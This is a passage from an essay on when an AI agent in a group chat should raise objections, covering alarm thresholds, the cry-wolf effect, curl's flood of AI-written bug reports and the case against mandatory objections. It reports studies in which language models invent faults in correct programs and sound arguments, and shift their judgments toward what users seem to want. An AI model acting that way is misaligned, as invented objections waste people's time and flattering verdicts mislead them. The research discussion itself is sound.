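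The developer needs separate labels for each level of stakes, because severe faults are usually rarer than small ones and the agent may be better or worse at spotting them. If there are too few real examples, the developer can plant severe faults in copies of old discussions and check whether the agent catches them, as MagicSchool did. This test measures the agent's recall but not its precision in ordinary use.

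The developer should then check the chosen thresholds on discussions that were not used to choose them, because a threshold that looks best on one set of labels does so partly by luck. The developer should repeat the check whenever the underlying model or the group changes. When a supplier upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's evaluator for factual accuracy, the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not suddenly become worse. If the lawyer who used to catch contract problems leaves the group, the base rate of uncaught problems rises and the old threshold becomes too strict.

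### Learning from objections the agent withheld

Once the agent starts speaking, the group's response to its objections is the easiest evidence to collect, but relying on it alone gives a biased picture. With the strict threshold, the agent would make about six objections and be right about five. Its record would look excellent, but it wouldn't show that the middle threshold could have caught three more faults for about four more false alarms.

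The same bias can stop an agent from learning about a whole subject. Suppose its first two objections about staffing happen to be wrong, so it lowers its scores for that subject and stops raising such objections. It then gets no evidence that could correct those scores, even if most of its later objections would have been right.

Logging withheld objections reduces this bias if somebody reviews them. MagicSchool's system records cases in which the repeated runs disagreed, without sending them to the main queue. An agent could likewise log every objection it withheld, and members could review a random sample each month. By then they may know whether the contract contained the clause or the data took 30 hours to copy. Reviewing only the withheld objections that later proved important would exaggerate how often the agent should have spoken.

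A log cannot show how people would have reacted to an objection they never saw, but the agent can run small random trials to find out. It might raise a random tenth of the objections just below the threshold. If 100 objections fall in that range, and three of the ten it raises are right, the best estimate is that about 30 of the 100 were right. Ten is a small sample, so the developer should collect more results before changing the threshold.

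The agent can also withhold a random share of the objections just above the threshold, to see how often the group finds the fault without help. Members should agree to these trials beforehand. The agent should never withhold an objection at random when the potential loss is large or the group could not undo the decision.

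## How false alarms teach a group to ignore the agent

The comparison of loose, middle and strict thresholds assumed that the group heeds 40% of the agent's objections, however often the agent is wrong, but real groups heed an agent less when it is often wrong. If the agent reports missing contract clauses three times, and each time the clauses turn up in a schedule, the five people will probably skim its fourth message, which may be the one about their customer records. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. In hospitals, where monitors can sound all day, staff call it *alarm fatigue*.

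Designers often cause the problem by trying to be safe. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that designers in safety-related work usually set alarm thresholds so low that the system misses almost nothing. Most of the alarms are then false. An agent that objected whenever the contract had a 4% chance of being faulty would follow the same approach.

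### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

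Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% of them is right only about 63% of the time.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The system always flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the sound ones. The researchers changed only how common the faulty containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct. Each student practiced on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the system's true record.

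In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all of them. Many individuals responded to almost every alarm or almost none, although the averages resemble probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all.

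Ignoring the alarms was often sensible. When an alarm is more likely to be false than true and nobody can check it, ignoring it is right more often than responding and leaves more time for other work. A group that stops reading an unreliable agent's messages may be using its time well, so reminding people to pay attention will not fix the problem.

### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, another 80 students could take about eight seconds to inspect a container before deciding. Almost all of the ignoring disappeared. Even students whose alarms were false 90% of the time checked nearly every alarm, and they made the right decision on 98% of them. In the third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and the 60 students still checked most alarms unless 90% of the alarms were true.

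Workload mattered more. In the fourth experiment, 60 students had a third task to do at the same time. Students whose alarms were correct only 10% of the time went back to ignoring most of them, although those whose alarms were correct 30% of the time still checked more than half.

An agent that quotes the clause and links to the page is therefore more likely to keep people's attention than one that only states a worry. But every check takes time. Among students whose alarms were right half the time or less, those who could check completed about 19% fewer arithmetic orders than those who could not. Easy checking can keep a group listening to a poor agent that wastes the group's time. The group is most likely to stop checking when it is busy, perhaps just before a deadline.

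### Trusting the agent's silence

In 2004, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two kinds of trust in an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, as when the five people reopen the contract because the agent objects. *Reliance* is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent, as when they sign the contract without reading it because the agent has said nothing.

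In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who kept a moving target centered on a screen while watching a gauge for failures. Some had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and others had one that missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. The false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Even when the aid was silent, students whose aid gave false alarms followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

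*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports a similar asymmetry. Sixty students searched blurred images for a particular digit after a red or green light indicated whether it was there. When only 75% of the red lights were correct, students ignored the green lights, although 90% of those were correct. Making the green lights less accurate did not change how students responded to red ones. The researchers suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves.

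The evidence conflicts on whether false alarms also make people distrust an alarm system's silence. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that students trusted silence even when 90% of the alarms were false, as long as silence was nearly always justified.

Some loss of reliance on an objecting agent could be healthy. With the middle threshold, the agent would stay silent at about 987 of the 1,000 moments in the earlier example, and only two of those would contain a fault. Its silence would be right 99.8% of the time, but faults are so rare that an agent that never objected would be right 99% of the time. The agent might still miss the contract, and if the lawyer skips the contract because the agent has not objected, the group loses a check it used to have.

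### Habituation and reasoned discounting

People may stop responding to a signal because of *habituation*, in which their response fades with repetition whether or not the signal is accurate, as when someone stops noticing a ticking clock. They may also stop because of *reasoned discounting*, in which they trust the source less because it has made mistakes.

The chemical plant experiments suggest that discounting matters more than habituation. The system's error rates imply that when 90% of its alarms were correct, it sounded for about 73 of every 100 containers. Students in the first experiment responded to nearly all of those alarms. When 10% were correct, it sounded for only about 42, and students ignored most of them. If habituation were the main cause, the students who heard more alarms should have ignored more of them.

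Magpies show a similar pattern. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played wild birds a series of eight alarm calls. When no snake was present, the share of time the birds spent watching for danger fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the last. When a snake was present, it fell only from 72% to 56%, which could have been chance. But seeing the snake may have kept the birds alert, so what they learned about the calls may not fully explain the difference.

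The two causes need different remedies. New wording or a new color might restore a response that has faded through habituation. A group that has learned the agent is usually wrong needs a more accurate agent, because a change in presentation should do little to win back its attention and would waste more of its time if it did.

### Evidence that the effect is weaker outside the laboratory

Air traffic controllers seem to tolerate many false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from live air traffic control, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 47% were false. Controllers in facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often begun to act before the alert sounded.

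These controllers were watching the aircraft on radar, so they could judge each alert against what they already saw. They were also trained for a job in which missing a real danger could kill people. A group that has not read the contract has nothing to check the agent's objection against, and nobody has trained it to respond. The study covered only five facilities, which limits how well it could detect a gradual decline.

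*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference. In the paper's second experiment, people ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable. The cry-wolf effect is therefore real, but its size depends on the stakes, people's workload and whether they can check for themselves.

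### A chat agent that misjudged quiet members

*To Err is AI* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest experiment to an agent in a group chat. Groups of three to six strangers, 175 people in all, had 25 minutes to write a three-sentence tweet advertising a bake sale. Every group included a scripted member who sent only two short messages. An agent called FacilitatorBot reported twice on who was contributing too little.

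In some groups, the agent privately told every member that they were among the quiet ones, which was a false alarm for most of them. In others, it reported that nobody was quiet, and so missed the scripted member. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to use the agent.

| FacilitatorBot's error | Without a repair message | With a repair message |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged active members | 2.69 | 2.81 |
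| Missed the quiet member | 4.96 | 4.33 |

An agent that sent only general teamwork advice made no errors but scored 4.01, so people preferred the agent that missed the quiet member. The false alarms did have one benefit. Without the repair message, the wrongly flagged groups scored 37% higher on a count of messages weighted by quality, though their tweets were not significantly better.

In the repair message, the agent asked members whether they agreed with its assessment. If they disagreed, it apologized and corrected itself. The repair barely changed how willing the wrongly flagged members were to use the agent, although it reduced the harm to their experience of the discussion. One of them explained that the agent should not have made the mistake "in the first place". Four suspected it had made the errors on purpose.

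The large gap between 2.69 and 4.96 probably overstates how much more people dislike false alarms than misses. In the false alarm, the agent accused people of contributing too little, while in the miss it told them that everyone was contributing. One participant believed this "because we got that message twice". An agent that overlooks a gap in a contract wouldn't offer that kind of reassurance. The experiment also predates current language models, and FacilitatorBot followed a fixed script, so a modern agent with a specific, sourced objection might get a better reception. Still, two messages were enough to turn a group against the agent in this experiment.

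### What happened to curl

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have dealt with far more AI-written warnings than any experiment could include. The project used to pay for reports of security flaws, but AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, tried several remedies before the project ended the payments at the start of February 2026. According to the technology news site LWN, he required reporters to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and shamed them publicly, which helped only a little.

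Report quality then recovered. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that poor AI reports were no longer a problem and that the confirmed share was back to 15–16%, about the 2024 level. Better AI tools probably helped, since almost every report now involved AI, and the end of the payments may also have discouraged careless reporters. A precision of 15% is no better than the loose threshold's, but the maintainers accept it because a missed flaw could affect so many devices and many of the unconfirmed reports describe ordinary bugs.

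The reports had improved, but there were too many to manage. By May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026), the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and he was spending almost all his time checking them. He added that the maintainers could have ignored the reports but felt responsible for the software. They behaved like the students who kept checking doubtful alarms, until the workload became too much.

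In July, the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Within days they felt relieved and returned to work they had neglected, Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The flood of reports they had feared did not come when they reopened. In his weekly update of August 8, 2026, Stenberg counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed low-severity flaw.

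A group can lose interest in an agent because it is often wrong or because it is right about more things than people have time to deal with, and precision measures only the first problem.

### How a falling heed rate changes the best threshold

The table below shows how many faults the group would act on at each of the three thresholds from the earlier example, which had ten faults in 1,000 moments, under three assumptions about the heed rate. The first keeps the rate at 40%. The second sets it equal to the agent's precision, as in probability matching. The third assumes that people heed every objection the agent makes if more than half of its objections are right, and none otherwise.

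| Threshold | Precision | Faults caught | Acted on: fixed 40% | Acted on: equals precision | Acted on: all or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 15% | 9 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Middle | 62% | 8 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8 |
| Strict | 83% | 5 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 5 |

If the heed rate equals precision, the middle threshold is the best choice. With the loose threshold, the agent finds the most faults, but the group fixes the fewest. The loose threshold also produces the most false alarms, so it would be the worst choice however large the loss. The earlier advice to use it for losses above about 340 hours depended on a constant heed rate.

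The middle threshold's lead over the strict one is less secure. The strict threshold catches five faults instead of eight, so it does better if people heed its alarms more than 1.6 times as often. If the heed rate equals precision, people heed them only about 1.35 times as often, and the middle threshold stays ahead. But if people punished errors more severely, so that the heed rate equaled the square of precision, the strict threshold would lead by 3.5 heeded faults to 3.1.

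People may be much more forgiving of false alarms when they can check them. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, about 56% of the alarms from the error-prone aid were true. Students agreed with 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, because they could read the gauge. If a group heeded 90% of correct objections at every threshold, it would again act on the most faults with the loose threshold, 8.1 compared with 7.2 for the middle threshold. But it would have to deal with about 45 more false alarms to fix roughly one extra fault.

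Nobody appears to have measured how the heed rate changes with precision when an AI agent objects in a real workplace. Students responding to hundreds of alarms are a poor substitute, and they had far more experience from which to estimate the system's accuracy than a group would have. An agent with the middle threshold raises only about 13 objections in 1,000 moments, so people may judge it on the first few. If errors are independent, the chance that the first three objections are all wrong is about 6% with the middle threshold and about 61% with the loose one. A new agent should therefore start with a stricter threshold than the calculation recommends, and the developer can relax it after measuring how often the group follows up.

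### Checking before speaking

The most reliable way to keep a group listening is to discard false alarms before anyone sees them. Agarwal used AI agents to look for software defects and had other agents try to disprove each finding. These reviewers rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Some of them saw only the claim, so that the argument for it would not sway them.

Reviewers could still agree and be wrong. Ten of them unanimously endorsed a report of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but a single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. In another case, the reviewers unanimously rejected a finding that later proved to be a real vulnerability. For the database contract, the equivalent test is to open the missing schedule and look for the guarantee. The group would learn more from that than from ten more opinions about whether the guarantee is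 likely to be there.

### Interruption budgets

The simplest interruption budget is a quota, such as three objections a week. A quota protects people from too many interruptions even when the agent's confidence scores are poor, and it forces the agent to leave out small points.

An agent with a fixed quota of objections can't compare today's objection with one it has not yet found. Suppose it is allowed three a week and uses them all by Tuesday, on faults that would waste ten hours each. On Thursday, an hour before the company signs a contract, it discovers that the contract is missing a guarantee. The quota would prevent it from raising the most valuable objection of the week.

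The curl project took this risk when it set its budget to zero for July. The body that oversees vulnerability records had told the maintainers that they must answer reports of some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg judged the danger to be small, so he went ahead and ignored the one report that reached his private email. No emergency followed. On September 15, six weeks after the project reopened, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg later explained that the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had arrived at the beginning of July, it might have waited a month.

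Tang and colleagues' shadow price avoids most of this danger by subtracting a penalty from the value of every interruption. With the figures from the database example, objecting to a ten-hour fault has a net value of 12 minutes, so a penalty of 15 minutes would rule it out. Objecting to the contract has a net value of about 23 hours, so no reasonable penalty would stop it. The penalty can rise as the agent speaks more. A developer who prefers a simple quota should at least exempt faults that would cause large or irreversible losses.

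### Graded urgency and batching

An exemption for serious faults works only if the agent does not call everything serious. Researchers who report flaws to curl have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and LWN quotes Stenberg's complaint that "every report is labeled critical." The maintainers could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below the two highest grades. AI agents can exaggerate without being paid to. Agarwal's reviewers lowered the severity of eight of the nine findings they rechecked. A developer should therefore compare the agent's urgency labels with members' own ratings and adjust the labels, just as they would adjust the agent's confidence.

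Since October 26, 2026, curl has accepted private reports only for flaws of high or critical severity. Everything else goes to the project's public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess it. Stenberg expects the work per report to stay the same but hopes more people will share it. An agent could similarly interrupt only for urgent objections and put the rest in a shared document.

A label can also convey how likely the fault is. Manzey and colleagues point to *likelihood alarms*, which indicate how probable a problem is and have improved people's decisions when they could not check for themselves. Likelihood and urgency need separate labels, because a 20% chance of losing the customer records and a definite spelling mistake call for very different responses.

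Batching suits points that are correct but minor. In one set of 45 AI findings about curl, Stenberg and the other maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and judged only four not to be faults. Most of the findings were useful, but few needed attention that day. Stenberg advises people with several findings to ask whether the team would like them separately or as a list, perhaps at a slow pace.

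An agent could collect such points, including the inconsistent database name, in a weekly note. It should leave out serious objections, which people could easily skip in a list, and anything the group might act on before the note appears. Batching reduces interruptions without making the agent more accurate, so people will also soon stop reading a note full of mistakes.

### Showing the record and admitting mistakes

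An agent can tell people how often it has been right, for example that members confirmed eight of its last 13 objections. The students in the chemical plant experiments saw figures like these and broadly responded in line with them. Sharing this record should help an accurate agent whose first few objections happened to be wrong. It will make people ignore an inaccurate agent sooner, which is also useful.

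Good accuracy figures may not be enough to win people's trust. The students who searched blurred images got feedback after every decision, yet they would still have done better by just following the lights. An overall figure can also mislead. If the agent is right in 90% of its objections about misquoted clauses but only 30% of those about staffing problems, people need to see the two rates separately. With so few objections a month, both rates will be imprecise for a long time.

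When an objection turns out to be wrong, the agent should withdraw it in the same place it raised it, so that nobody acts on it later. Results from Do and colleagues suggest that an apology will not restore people's willingness to use the agent. Their participants' comments suggest that an agent looks unreliable if it reverses itself whenever someone disagrees. The agent should withdraw its objection to the contract if somebody produces the guarantee, but keep it on record if somebody only says that the supplier seems trustworthy.

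## The case against requiring the agent to find an objection

A developer who worries that the agent will stay silent too often could impose a *mandatory objection* rule, which requires it to report at least one objection to every proposal. In ordinary discussion this rule would do more harm than good, though developers have good reasons to want it.

### Why a requirement is attractive

Requiring the agent to find an objection makes dissent legitimate. *Minority influence in organizations* (De Dreu and Beersma, 2001) describes how majorities press dissenters to keep quiet, exclude them, or hide evidence that supports them. In one survey it reviews, consultants, engineers and managers were more willing to disagree if their team had reacted well to dissent before. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't establish which came first. Still, nobody can accuse an agent of disloyalty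 for following its instructions, and people who see a group take its objections calmly may become more willing to voice their own.

Requiring an objection could also counteract models that approve too easily. Agarwal cites a study in which AI judges accepted 96% of good outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of bad ones. An agent with that habit would approve most faulty plans, and the rule forbids approval. The rule also forces the agent to search for problems, whereas an agent that may stay silent could do so after a glance at the contract without anyone knowing.

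Several institutions have required someone to object, for similar reasons. The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that their miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983.

Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to challenge its own assessments after Egypt and Syria surprised the country in October 1973. Analysts had kept believing that Egypt was not ready for war despite signs that it was preparing to attack. The department's nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". People often call the practice the "tenth man" rule, under which the tenth person must disagree if the other nine agree. That version comes largely from the novel and film *World War Z*. The real department writes papers that argue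 for alternative assessments. It still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023, though one failure is little evidence of how often such a department helps.

In a *pre-mortem*, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, the members of a group imagine that their plan has failed, and each writes down possible reasons. Everyone has to contribute, so nobody stands out as disloyal. But no one has to claim that the plan is faulty, so a pre-mortem demands less than a mandatory objection does.

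### What the group learns from an objection

Suppose one plan in ten has a serious fault that the group has not noticed. An agent required to find an objection will object to all ten, so the group learns nothing from the fact that it objected, and the chance of a fault is still 10%.

Now suppose a selective agent objects to 80% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 plans, it objects to eight of the ten faulty ones and nine of the 90 sound ones. Eight of its 17 objections concern faulty plans, so an objection raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 47%. It stays silent on the other 83 plans, of which two are faulty, so silence lowers the chance to about 2.4%. An agent required to object is never silent, so it can't give the group this reassurance.

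The tenth-man rule has the same weakness. If the tenth person objects whenever the other nine agree, the nine learn nothing new from the fact that someone objected.

A defender of the requirement can reply that people should judge an objection by its content, since a contract that lacks a guarantee lacks it regardless of why the agent looked. That is true, but it means the group has to examine every objection with equal care. In the database example, a false alarm wastes 90 person-minutes, so the mandatory agent would waste 135 person-hours on the 90 sound plans, while the selective agent would waste 13.5 person-hours on nine of them.

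In return, the mandatory agent would object to two more faulty plans, but perhaps not to their faults. The selective agent stayed silent on those two because it had found nothing strong enough to raise, so an agent forced to speak might object to something trivial, such as the database's name. Suppose it named the right fault both times and each fault would waste 200 hours. As in the database example, the group has a 50% chance of missing each fault without help and a 40% chance of heeding the objection. The two objections would then save 80 hours on average (2 × 200 × 0.5 × 0.4), less than the extra 121.5 hours lost to false alarms. With faults twice as large, the objections would save more time than the extra false alarms wasted, but only if people went on heeding an agent that was wrong nine times out of ten.

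Predictable objections can lose their effect even when the objector is sincere. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* recalls that Henry Wallich, a US Federal Reserve governor who worried about inflation more than his colleagues did, lamented in the 1970s that his repeated dissents had stopped working. The article suggests rotating the role of devil's advocate or giving it to two people at once. Neither would help much with an AI agent, because two copies of a model will tend to make the same points and the same mistakes.

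### Assigned dissent and authentic dissent

Psychologists have compared devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against a proposal, with *authentic* dissenters, who hold the opposing view. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment she began in 1998. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to pay an injury victim. All of them favored less than $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the other members were preprogrammed.

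In one condition, everybody appeared to agree. In another, one member argued for a large payment out of conviction. In the third, one member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending the view they already held.

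Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if people knew that the advocate believed the argument. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and the experimenters' accomplice typed the same scripted comments in every group. The accomplice was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to hold the opposite opinion, or one known to agree with the script.

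The authentic dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, even the one who believed the argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a role because they can't change that person's mind.

One of the better arguments for mandatory objections is Nemeth's claim that dissent makes people think more widely even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, a false alarm has a benefit that the cost formula leaves out, and an agent should object more often than the formula implies. But in her own experiments, assigning someone to dissent removed that benefit. The experiments also counted thoughts and solutions rather than measuring whether groups made correct decisions.

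*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, would mainly seek information that supported their group's favored option. In some groups all three members had favored the same option beforehand, and in others they had disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence helped explain the effect, presumably because people who are less sure of an answer are more willing to look at evidence against it.

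Real dissenters may also help because they know different things. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision in which each member had only part of the information. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand chose better than groups whose members all initially preferred the same inferior candidate. A devil's advocate who has read only what everybody else has read cannot supply missing facts, but an agent that has read a contract nobody else has opened might.

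Other evidence is more favorable to the devil's advocate. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also report that in earlier research, groups with a devil's advocate outperformed groups that relied on an expert's unchallenged advice.

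*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies published over 50 years. The experiments favored devil's advocacy, while the field and case studies supported dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. Most people in the experiments were students, and most in the field studies were practicing managers.

Much of the conflict comes from the findings using different comparisons. Schwenk's finding compares a devil's advocate with no challenge, while Nemeth's main finding compares one with an authentic dissenter. An assigned critic could easily be better than no critic and worse than an authentic dissenter. But Nemeth's devil's advocates didn't help measurably even compared with no dissent. The tasks may explain this. In studies of business strategy, the critic typically attacks the assumptions of a particular plan,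 which gives people specific points to consider, whereas Nemeth held the arguments constant to isolate the effect of the role.

Assigned and authentic dissent can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) tested whether groups of three would keep backing a losing option when they repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate did so less. The role may give people who already have doubts a chance to voice them. MacBride (2015) reports research at Stanford in favor of having a careful, constructive contrarian on every team, but that contrarian is one person or a small minority pointing out weaknesses, and the role doesn't have to be assigned.

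An AI agent comes closest to authentic dissent when it could stay silent but objects because its own assessment favors doing so. A rule that requires objections removes that choice, and people who know about the rule have reason to treat every objection as a performance. It is less clear whether they would see even an agent that objects selectively as a sincere dissenter. Researchers have begun to test AI devil's advocates in human groups, and these tests address that question more directly than experiments with human actors.

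### Models that invent faults

A language model told to oppose a sound plan may confidently describe a fault that doesn't exist, whereas a person can let everyone see that their argument is weak.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to judge whether each program met the written requirements without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The fullest prompt also told the model to explain and fix the fault if it answered no. The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs from the two larger sets of tasks.

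| Model | HumanEval, yes or no | HumanEval, explain and fix | MBPP, yes or no | MBPP, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 36% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 59% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 75% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 61% | 74% |

All five models rejected more correct programs with the fuller prompt, although it did not state that a fault existed. Asking the models to explain a "no" seems to have made them more likely to answer "no". The fuller prompt did help GPT-4o reject faulty HumanEval programs. It accepted none of them with that prompt, compared with 2.4% when it answered only yes or no.

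This was a poor tradeoff because, under the fuller prompt, GPT-4o came close to objecting to everything, and its objections lost most of their value as evidence of a fault. If one program in ten were faulty, a rejection under the short prompt would raise the chance of a fault from 10% to about 29%, while a rejection under the fuller prompt would raise it to only about 13%.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 mistaken rejections by the reason the model gave. In 87% of them, the model invented one of four kinds of fault. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

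| Invented fault | Share | What it might look like in the database discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing, often with no example of a failure | 48% | "The migration plan has gaps" |
| The program breaks a requirement that nobody set | 14% | "The plan lacks board approval", which it doesn't need |
| The program goes wrong at a boundary | 13% | "The contract ends a day too early", when the date is correct |
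| The program breaks a requirement that the model misread | 12% | "The supplier must hold no copies", when the requirement concerns old copies only |

Most of the invented faults would have been serious if they were real, so somebody would have had to check them. Complaints about style or speed were much rarer. A mandatory objection to a sound plan can therefore be less trivial and harder to dismiss than a developer might expect.

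An objection can also give the wrong reason for a correct verdict. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation identified the right type of bug only 58–71% of the time, depending on the set of tasks, although it nearly always described the symptom correctly. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also graded the explanations. In 57 of 61 cases where GPT-4o's verdict and explanation contradicted each other, it rejected a program that its explanation supported. A group that relies only on an objection's content therefore needs to check more than whether the argument sounds plausible.

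All five models are old, so the rates for current ones may be much lower. But *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that current models can still become overcritical. In the experiment, users told an agent about a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as a failed exam, and complained that others had reassured them instead of correcting them. The agent could save a note for later sessions. About 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, and most framed it as a lasting preference.

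The agent judged 40 sound arguments in a new session with such a note loaded. Without notes, none of the five Claude models claimed to find flaws in more than 4% of them. With notes, the share rose to about 65% for Claude Sonnet 5, 61% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. All five models also gave fully correct mathematical proofs lower grades than they deserved. When comparing a user's poem with a weaker one, Opus 4.7 preferred the user's poem 24% of the time, down from 55%.

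These results cover only sound work, so they don't show how many more real flaws the notes would help an agent catch. But even if Opus 4.7 with its notes caught every faulty argument, an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed would have only about a 16% chance once Opus 4.7 had criticized it.

Liang and colleagues also tested notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event, and these made the models more lenient instead. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions with the notes, compared with 22% without them. The models' judgments shifted toward what the user seemed to want. Requiring an objection uses the same tendency in the opposite direction, so it replaces excessive agreement with excessive criticism without making the agent better at telling sound plans from faulty ones.

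### Requiring the search but not the objection

Someone who accepts these arguments can still defend part of the requirement. The developer could require the agent to search every proposal for faults but accept "no objection worth raising" as a complete answer. This keeps the best feature of the mandatory rule, which is that the agent can't approve a plan without examining it, and the search takes none of the group's time.

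Allowing the agent to find nothing isn't enough by itself, though. Jin and Chen's models were free to approve every program, and the agents with notes were free to praise every argument, but they found faults anyway. The agent still needs a threshold for objecting, and a developer who evaluates it has to give full credit for silence on sound plans. If the evaluation rewards the agent only for finding faults, "no objection" will count as failure even if the instructions allow it.

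An agent told to keep looking until it has checked every possible fault will also raise more false alarms, unless it sets a stricter threshold for raising one. Suppose the agent considers ten possible faults in a sound plan, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly passing the threshold. The chance that at least one passes is about 18%. With 50 possible faults, it is about 64%.

The developer also needs evidence that the agent searched for objections, so the log of withheld objections should list the claims the agent checked and the documents it opened. If somebody asks for the result, the agent should describe what it checked: "I compared the plan with the contract and the budget and found nothing worth raising. I did not have Schedule 3." Answering only "no objection" would encourage people to rely too much on the agent's silence.

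The agent could still be required to object, but also to state the probability that its objection is correct, so that people could ignore one it rated at 3%. If the probabilities were accurate, the group would get as much information as it would from an agent that objects selectively. But models are often poorly calibrated, and five people would still have to read an objection that was probably wrong.

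To reduce wrongful rejections, Jin and Chen used a filter that ran both the rejected program and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests. If the original passed and the fix behaved identically or made things worse, the filter overturned the rejection. On HumanEval, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16%, but it also let through slightly more faulty programs. The filter relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, which are better than anything a group discussing a plan would have. An agent can still ask itself what the group should do differently if the objection is right. If it can't name a change, or the change wouldn't improve the plan, it should drop the objection.

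### Ordering agents to attack the objection

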